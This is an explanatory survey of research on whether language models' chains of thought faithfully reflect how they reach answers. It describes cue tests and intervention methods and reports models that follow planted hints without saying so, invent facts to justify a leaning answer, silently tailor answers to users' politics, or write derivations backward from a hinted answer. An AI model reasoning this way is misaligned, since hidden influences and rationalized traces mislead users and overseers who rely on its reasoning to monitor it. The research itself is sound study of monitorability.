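# Are chains of thought faithful explanations? How simulation and step attribution test them

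## What would make a chain of thought an explanation of the answer?

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a question before it gives its final answer. Many current models write this text on their own, but older ones did so when a user told them to think step by step. It often improves the answers, for example in mathematics. It also seems to explain why the model answered as it did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They found that about a fifth of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model actually computed.

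### How the text could cause the answer

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is the chain of thought, and a step is one unit of it. Researchers usually split the trace into steps at the end of each sentence or at each blank line. This is convenient, but how much reasoning a sentence contains depends a good deal on the model's training data.

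A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It runs the question and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers, which yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The answer is the last part of this text, and the model produces it the same way as the reasoning, computing it from the question and the whole chain of thought.

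One pass through a model's layers allows only a fixed amount of sequential work. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that searches and other computations of open-ended length do not fit into a single pass. Writing a trace gets round this limit, because the model can write down a partial result and base later computation on it. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result for an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It shows that such a transformer can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps if it may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n.

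Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought applies Pythagoras' theorem, 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds up the sides: 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. When the model writes that sum, it can use the 13 it has already written. If it does, the line with the 13 is one of the causes of the answer.

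But the model can also read the question when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths that information can take. One runs from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer (P → C → A), and the other runs straight from the prompt to the answer (P → A). A model that saw the 5-12-13 triangle many times in training may have the answer, 30, as soon as it reads the question, and write out the derivation anyway.

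Both paths can be active at once. Transformers do many things in parallel, and Barez and colleagues point out that a model asked for √144 might simultaneously recall the fact, run a procedure and match the question to similar ones. A single written sequence can present at most one of these routes. So a trace that comes before the answer could be a cause of it, but the order alone doesn't show that it is.

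### Summaries and after-the-fact explanations

Users of commercial products often never see the trace. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Thinking*, describes the visible text as a summary, never the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, which the model that did the thinking does not see. On many recent Claude models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning and offers a summary on request.

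A summary of a model's reasoning can look exactly like the reasoning itself. Anthropic's sample request asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the response summarizes the reasoning in a few lines of Euclid's algorithm ending in 21. The thinking model never read those lines, so they cannot have helped it reach the answer. At best they accurately report a raw trace that did help. Hiding the raw trace also limits research, because outsiders can show the summary to a reader but cannot delete a sentence from the trace and see what the model does next.

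In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and writes a justification afterwards. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, had models label hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive, then put the label into a new prompt and asked for the main reasons behind it. The justification comes too late to have caused the label. It could still describe the cause correctly, but nothing in the procedure ensures that, and a model can argue for whichever label the prompt contains. In one of their examples, GPT-4 cited a review's positive language as a reason to think it truthful and, when given the other label, as a reason to think it deceptive.

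### Faithful, plausible, valid, complete

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes from earlier work on other kinds of model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. They worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the program made the prediction.

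A chain of thought is valid if its steps are correct and follow from one another, and complete if it mentions every factor that influenced the answer. The triangle example shows how it can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose the model has memorized the answer, 30, and the derivation has no influence on what it answers. The trace is valid because every line is right, and plausible because most readers would accept it, but it is not faithful. Now suppose the model writes that the square root of 169 is 14, writes 14 into the sum and answers 31. That trace is invalid. If the model really did use the 14 to get its answer, the trace is also faithful, and it is useful because it shows where the answer went wrong. A faithful trace can also be implausible. The model might do its whole computation through a scrap like "5 12 13, 30", which readers would not find convincing.

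Barez and colleagues add the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy the 32 into its last step as though it had done the addition itself, and then answer 32. The trace is plausible to a reader who doesn't redo the sum, but it has none of the other three properties.

Completeness is the hardest property to separate from faithfulness. Suppose the prompt truthfully mentions that a friend also got 30. The model works through the theorem and relies on each line, but the remark makes it a little more likely to settle on 30. If its trace shows the work that produced the answer but omits the remark, the trace is faithful as far as it goes but incomplete. Conversely, if the remark alone determined the answer and the model wrote that the remark only confirmed its own calculation, the trace would mention every influence but misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

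Some researchers draw these distinctions differently. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means that a text is logically consistent with the question and its own earlier steps, which is closer to validity. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be complete. They also set two causal conditions, that the steps matter to the conclusion and that the conclusion depends on the steps. Nwadike and colleagues relay the objection that tests based on completeness confuse whether something was causally involved with whether the model's account was complete. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. With separate terms, a researcher can ask first whether the model used what it wrote, and then what it left out.

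A chain of thought does not have to be perfectly faithful to count as an explanation. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected that a determined critic would always find a counterexample to a claim of strict faithfulness. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation method might be faithful enough to be useful for one task or kind of input but not for another. Barez and colleagues, though sceptical, also ask a chain of thought to record only the causally important operations and how they relate, rather than every internal operation.

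### Tests that use a reader

Researchers can't directly look up how the model reached its answer, so they test indirectly whether the chain of thought explains it. In one group of tests, they give the unchanged text to a reader, who may be a person or a second model.

The tasks go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who thought that their field relied too much on recognising a good explanation when one saw it. They suggested simple experiments with ordinary people:

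- **Preference.** People see two explanations and choose the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** People see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an explanation, an input and an output, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the previous task. The experimenter edits the input, and people predict what the model will do with it. Researchers studying chains of thought use "counterfactual simulation" in this sense.

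Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added verification. They invented rules about the diets and medicines of aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to name a food that would suit a given alien (simulation), say whether a suggested food agreed with the rules (verification), or say whether that food would still be suitable if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual). They also rated how easy each explanation was to use.

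Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and those rules determined the right response. Their experiment measured whether people could use an explanation, not whether the explanation was true of some system. With a chain of thought, it is uncertain whether the explanation is true of the model that wrote it. Verification also changes, because the reader has to decide whether the model's answer is correct instead of checking a recommendation against a rule book.

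People's preference for an explanation shows at best that it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If a text helps people verify answers, it is useful for catching mistakes, but Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that this does not make it faithful. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the highlights that look more sensible, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

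Forward simulation can show that the text contains enough information to determine the answer. Jia and colleagues call this sufficiency and write it as a low value of H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A given the chain of thought C. Sufficiency is a weak property by itself, partly because an explanation can achieve it by giving the answer away. They also define completeness, which requires I(P; A | C) to be close to zero, meaning that the prompt P adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who already has the chain of thought. A chain of thought can be complete in this sense without mentioning every influence on the answer. Because I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C), a chain of thought that ends in "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" meets the condition if it makes the answer 32 certain, even if it never mentions the hint behind the 32.

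Counterfactual simulation is a stricter test of a text, and of the reader tests it probably comes closest to measuring faithfulness. Zhao and Daumé give the usual argument for using it as a proxy, which is that a more faithful explanation holds more information about how the model decides and so should make the model easier for an observer to predict. It is less safe to infer that an explanation is faithful because it helps an observer predict the model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace that inference to an assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A model that recalls square roots and a model that calculates them could give the same answer to every question in a test, and an explanation that described the wrong model's method would still get a perfect score.

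### Tests that change the text

To find out whether a model used its chain of thought, researchers have to change the chain and see what happens to the answer. Jia and colleagues call the property being tested necessity, meaning that the answer depends causally on the chain of thought, and they note that reading transcripts cannot reveal it. Intervention tests therefore change a step, delete it, cut the chain short or have the model regenerate part of it, and then compare the answers. An earlier method, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as erasure, removes the input words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. For chains of thought, Nwadike and colleagues state that if a model depends on a step that bears on the solution, changing that step should change the output in a predictable way.

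In the triangle problem, an experimenter could replace the 13 with a 14 and let the model continue. An answer of 31 would be good evidence that the model used the number written in the trace. The trace could still omit other influences on the answer that no edit to it would expose. Researchers look for some of these by planting a cue in the prompt. Some successful edits are also weaker evidence than others. If the experimenter changed the last line to "= 32" and the model answered 32, that might show only that the model copies its last line.

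An answer that stays at 30 is harder to interpret. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used it the first time and then reached the same number by another route when the step was removed or made wrong. This is quite possible because transformers compute in parallel. Barez and colleagues point out that a changed answer can be hard to interpret too. An edited trace may be text that the model would hardly ever write itself, so the answer may change because the text is unfamiliar and not because the step mattered. They consider telling these two explanations apart an unsolved problem.

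## Do models mention what swayed their answers?

An experimenter who plants a cue in the prompt knows in advance one influence on the answer, and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that most claims of unfaithfulness rely on such tests, and they think researchers have read too much into them.

### How the cue test works

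Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical version on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue and record its answer.
2. Choose a wrong option at random and ask again, this time with a cue in favour of that option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the option that the cue favoured.
4. Check whether the second trace acknowledges the cue.

The result is the number of acknowledgments divided by the number of switches. Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, although it measures whether the trace is complete with respect to one factor. The third step is needed because a trace need not mention a cue that made no difference. The filter is imperfect because a model whose answers vary between two options might switch for some other reason, and Young asked each question only once without a cue.

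Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one cue, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the top of the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on the next question even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the traces never mentioned the ordering and instead argued in detail for the wrong option. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result seems to rule out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If it did, a feature that none of the traces mention should not have been able to change the answer.

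Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of cue to test two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young notes that the traces that left the cue out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

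Young then tried the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 questions. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained almost none of this variation. The kind of cue made a large difference, and so did the method of checking the traces:

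| What the cue claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word patterns and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
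| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth cue, moving the favoured option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.)

Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag cheating, while admitting deference to an expert or to an earlier answer may conflict with training that encourages independent reasoning. That is a guess, and the two columns disagree most about these cues. The Claude judge had to decide whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. The other method accepted any trace with a phrase like "the professor said" and sent only the remaining traces to the panel. Presumably, the models nearly always mentioned the professor, and the judges disagreed about whether that counted as admitting the influence.

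Qwen3.5-27B comes first under one method and seventh under the other, although Young thinks the ranking of the models is stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes this to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Comparing rates from studies with different cues or judges makes little sense.

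The result also depends on whether the judge reads the trace or only the final answer. A cruder keyword search found words connected with the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Cues that arrive through tools

In these experiments the cue is part of the user's prompt. A model working as an agent can also pick up a cue from emails, notes and other material it fetches with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval to see whether the cue's location makes a difference. Its cues reveal what the user is like or would prefer to hear. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue reveals the user's politics. The same wording appears either in the user's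 message or as the result of a tool call. The cue is also either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

Gema and colleagues expect more of the trace than a mention. It has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They use three rates:

- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of cued answers that take the side the user prefers.
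- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those cue-following answers whose trace states the decision to tailor.
- The unverbalized adoption rate is CFR × (1 − VCR), the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without such a statement.

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those come with a stated decision, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

They tested 15 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Every model stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision more often for summaries than for raw material. Summaries kept an estimated advantage of 0.13 to 0.14 among cues that the models rated as equally clear, so the difference isn't simply due to raw material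 being harder to understand.

Instructing models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, most of the narrowing came from more unverbalized adoption of cues in user messages, which is not an improvement.

An answer can match a cue by coincidence. Each scenario has a cue for each side, so a model that ignored the cues but always took a side would match them half the time. The actual match rate was between 43% and 58%, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues count only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which should remove many coincidences but probably not all. Matches were rarest for raw material from tools, so coincidences may make up a larger share of them there. A trace should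 not report a decision the model never made, so coincidences could explain some of the gap.

### Influences that nobody planted

Models might behave differently on ordinary questions than on questions with a planted cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without planting any. They asked models whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. If a model keeps answering yes to both, something other than the areas must be affecting its answers, possibly a tendency to say yes to questions of that form.

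They wrote 7,400 such pairs and sampled ten traces for each question. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went the same way the model's answers leaned across the whole group of similar questions. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with DeepSeek-R1 at 5.3%.

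In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one version of the question and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse. It reached both answers by giving different dates for a film whose release date it had not learned. Each trace looks like a genuine comparison of two dates, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

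Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. The trace would then accurately show how the model reached its answer, even if the recalled facts were wrong. As some evidence against this explanation, they could detect part of the lean in the model's internal representations before the reasoning began.

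I would treat the percentages as upper estimates of rationalization, as many of the flagged pairs were ambiguous.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a rate of 16.3%. But in 84% of the pairs the researchers checked by hand, its reasoning was the same in both directions and it failed to reverse the final yes or no, which looks more like a mistake in the final answer than an invented justification.

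### Does an omission make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue from such findings that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless researchers also check that the model used it. They distinguish failures by what a reader can still learn from the chain of thought. If the model follows a cue without mentioning it and writes a justification for the cued answer, they consider the chain of thought actively misleading, because it describes a decision process that did not take place. If the model uses both its written reasoning and an unmentioned shortcut, they call the chain of thought lossy rather than false.

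One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside a Claude model. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading the derivation would get the order of events wrong, not just miss a detail.

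Barez and colleagues worry most about fields where mistakes have serious consequences. In their survey, 14 of 35 medical papers relied on chains of thought being faithful, compared with about a fifth of all papers. They respond to the objection that people rationalize too by arguing that others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users of chains of thought often fail to check them this way.

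Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so a trace can omit the professor and still correctly describe other reasoning the model relied on. A trace can also mention the professor when the professor had no influence on the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three cues. The professor cue was a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, and the metadata cue put the answer in XML tags. For the black-square cue, they used black squares to mark both the correct options in the worked examples and the option they wanted the model to choose. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces did not acknowledge the cue.

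They then tested the failed traces in two other ways, by replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis and by making the model unlearn individual steps. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces passed the ellipsis test, and the figure reached about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares cue. For each cue, at least half of that model's testable traces passed the unlearning test. Pass rates were much lower for other combinations of model, cue and dataset. For example, none of gemma-3-4b's 83 traces with the professor cue on one dataset passed the ellipsis test. Passing shows that a trace can matter to the answer without mentioning the cue, but not that it gives the right reason for the answer.

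### Asking for more than one trace

If a model omits a cue only because it has to be selective, it might mention the cue on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question to test this. For each question, let n be the number of traces that ended in the cued answer and c the number of those that acknowledged the cue. Then

faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

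where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k traces drawn from the n all leave the cue out, so faithful@k is the probability that at least one of them acknowledges it.

With the professor cue, faithful@k for gemma-3-4b rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square cues, faithful@k hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as more worth acknowledging than a tag or a square. They take the steep curve as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that the curves for all three cues would have grown similarly if acknowledgments occurred at random.

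The arithmetic doesn't support this. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, gemma-3-4b acknowledged the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched cases, or 17%. If each new trace had an independent 17% chance of doing so, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 16 traces acknowledged the professor. The model acknowledged the metadata in only 10 of 2,282 cases, and the same calculation gives 7%. Random acknowledgment at these two rates would therefore produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one.

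The judge that decides whether a trace acknowledges the cue is also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava compared it with their own labels on 100 cases. By their labels, only 36% of the traces it counted as acknowledging the cue did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Faithful@k is especially vulnerable to false positives because one among k traces is enough to count as a success. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the cue's words and got similar results, but that check doesn't cover faithful@k.

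### Can a cue work through a trace that omits it?

Their mediation analysis is better evidence. It separates the two paths from the prompt to the answer, one direct and one through the chain of thought. Let x be the original prompt and c the trace the model wrote for it. Let x_h be the prompt with the cue and c_h the trace the model wrote for that, without mentioning the cue. The experimenter can combine either prompt with either trace and read off p_h, the probability the model gives to the cued answer:

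- direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

Adding the cue to the prompt while keeping the old trace measures the direct effect, and swapping in the new trace without adding the cue measures the indirect effect.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which gives the model the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. Some traces worked mainly by making the other options less likely. Oddly, the traces that a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, wrote in the presence of the metadata made the cued answer less likely.

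This weakens the inference from Turpin and colleagues' experiment. A cue can change a trace that never mentions it, and those changes can influence the answer, so the cue may have worked partly through the written reasoning. However, if the trace already states the answer, some of the indirect effect could come from the model simply copying it.

A trace that omits the cue doesn't help the reader much. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a trace reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear, which leads to the cued option. The model may well have relied on that step, but nothing in the trace explains why it chose such a strange reading. Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still regard any notable amount of it as dangerous.

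### Cues that take work to use

A model can use a cue like "the answer is C" with almost no reasoning, in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't have to write anything about the cue. But if using a cue required a calculation too long for one pass, the model would have to write some of it down, and a reader could notice those steps even if the model never acknowledged using a hint.

The AI evaluator METR took up this distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, a lower bar than containing everything relevant to a decision. The experiments suggest that they might, and that traces can be informative when using the cue takes real reasoning. Barez and colleagues, who partly agree, expect traces to be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs its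 intermediate steps, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

FACE-Eval, by contrast, tests whether models tailor answers to a user's politics, which takes little calculation. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer was tailored to the user. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen tailored case above an untailored one, where 0.5 is chance. With both the answer and the trace, it reached 0.71 to 0.73. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages, and no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace, between 0.020 and 0.027 in every condition.

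### What an acknowledgment leaves open

Barez and colleagues point out that a high acknowledgment rate would not show that the model used the rest of its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example with no cue. In a word problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which is wrong for this problem. A few lines later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, without remarking on the change, and went on to the correct total. The 140 can't have come from the equation it wrote first.

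A trace can pass the cue test and still include steps the model didn't use. Suppose a prompt says that a professor believes the perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle is 32 cm. The model writes that it is giving weight to the professor's opinion, works through Pythagoras' theorem and answers 32. The trace passes because it acknowledges the cue, but the lines about the hypotenuse may have had no effect on the answer. To find out, an experimenter would have to change those lines and see whether the answer changes.

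## Do the traces readers prefer help them tell right answers from wrong ones?

Most people who use a language model can't edit its trace to see whether the answer changes, so they read the explanation and decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers study this by asking readers which explanation they prefer or whether the answer is right. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

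### Ranking explanations by preference

In preference ranking, a person or a second model picks the better of two explanations of the same answer. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each explanation i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i is preferred to j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set any one score to 0. Suppose readers compare three explanations of why the 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm: a full derivation (A), a two-line summary (B) and the bare numbers "5 12 13, 30" (C). They choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If C's score is 0, B's is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and A's is 0.41 + ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.50. The formula then predicts that readers would choose A over C about 82% of the time. Real choices rarely match such predictions exactly,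 so researchers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader. It compared two traces for the same problem, checking their overall structure and individual steps for errors and wasted effort, and chose the better one. Because the order of the traces can affect the verdict, they ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the pairs where the same trace won both times. They then used 103,000 of these pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula to train a smaller model to score traces.

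All the traces in those pairs led to right answers, so the judge could not favour a trace for having the better answer. Using the scores to choose among several traces still improved results by up to 19.3%. A preference can therefore give some indication of correctness, at least if the judge has detailed instructions about what to prefer.

### What the choices reward

Judges also have preferences that their instructions don't call for. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024), Kawabata and Sugawara held knockout tournaments between explanations. Llama-2 7B wrote eight explanations of a correct answer and judged them in pairs, voting five times on each pair with the order alternating.

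Kawabata and Sugawara used the tournament winners to train a second model to find the one valid explanation among five. On a set of science questions, it succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a model trained on any explanation that ended in the right answer. But when it chose among new solutions, it picked a right answer only slightly more often than the other model (54.8% against 52.4%).

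As Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of candidates to 64 and the number of votes to 20, the trained model got worse at finding valid explanations and the winning explanations got longer. They interpret this as repeated comparison amplifying the judge's preference for length. Although voting averages out random mistakes, it strengthens a consistent bias. For example, if a judge picks the longer of two equally good explanations 60% of the time, the longer one will win a five-vote contest 68% of the time and a 21-vote contest about 83% of the time, and it gets the same advantage again in the next round.

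In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which responses were more trustworthy, and their choices did not always match the responses' objective quality. Citing sources had the strongest positive effect on trust for factual and technical questions, but participants largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

Researchers can also have people rate one explanation at a time instead of asking them to choose between explanations. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) did this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with 100 people in four groups of 25. The questions were about overlapping periods in a person's life, such as where else someone worked while employed at a certain university. One group saw raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, another saw summaries of those traces, and a third saw explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards. The fourth saw short traces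 that a program assembled by naming the time relation and quoting the relevant fact, which guaranteed that the traces were correct.

Participants rated how well the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. On a scale of 1 to 5, the raw traces scored 3.31, the after-the-fact explanations 4.29, the summaries 4.53 and the program's traces 4.86. The raw traces were by far the most tiring to read, at 4.65 for mental demand compared with 2.31 for the program's traces. These ratings measure only how readable and convincing people found the text.

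### Judging whether the answer is right

In verification, a reader judges whether the model's answer is right, with or without an explanation. Researchers know the right answer, so they can count the reader's mistakes. They have to count them separately for right and wrong model answers, because an explanation that makes readers more trusting can raise their overall accuracy even while they catch fewer of the model's errors.

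Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| With an explanation | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 of 100 |

With the explanation, people miss 14 wrong answers instead of 8, even though their judgment seems to have improved by ten points. They would have done nearly as well (80 out of 100) by accepting every answer without reading the explanation.

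In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real people. Their 308 participants answered difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers generated Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular option was correct, whether or not it was. Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Even without explanations, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation also made people much less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

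Links to sources worked better. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta gave both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which tested answers drawn from a document, people who saw a model's explanation relied on the answers more than people who had only the PDF. They also trusted the AI more, though they did not trust the explanation itself any more than the PDF.

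An explanation that contradicts itself can still expose a mistake. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three questions, which people may have found easier anyway.

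### Raw traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

The explanations in that experiment were all written to defend a given answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such explanations with the model's own trace. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so that most could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

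Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw one text, which was either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found it helpful |
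|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People who read raw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. People found one-sided arguments the most helpful, and these led them to accept the most wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but the figures fit that conclusion only for one-sided arguments.

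Arguments for and against an answer helped people most overall, because they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Summaries had the same effect to a lesser degree. Seeing both sides may help because it gives readers a specific objection to weigh, which they would have to find on their own if they saw only a one-sided argument.

These differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap, such as 54.2% versus 46.9%, could easily be due to chance. The evidence that readers of raw traces accepted more right answers is somewhat stronger.

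Palod and colleagues also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and 40.9% for those who saw both sides, with the other groups in between. By this measure, every kind of explanation helped a little, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

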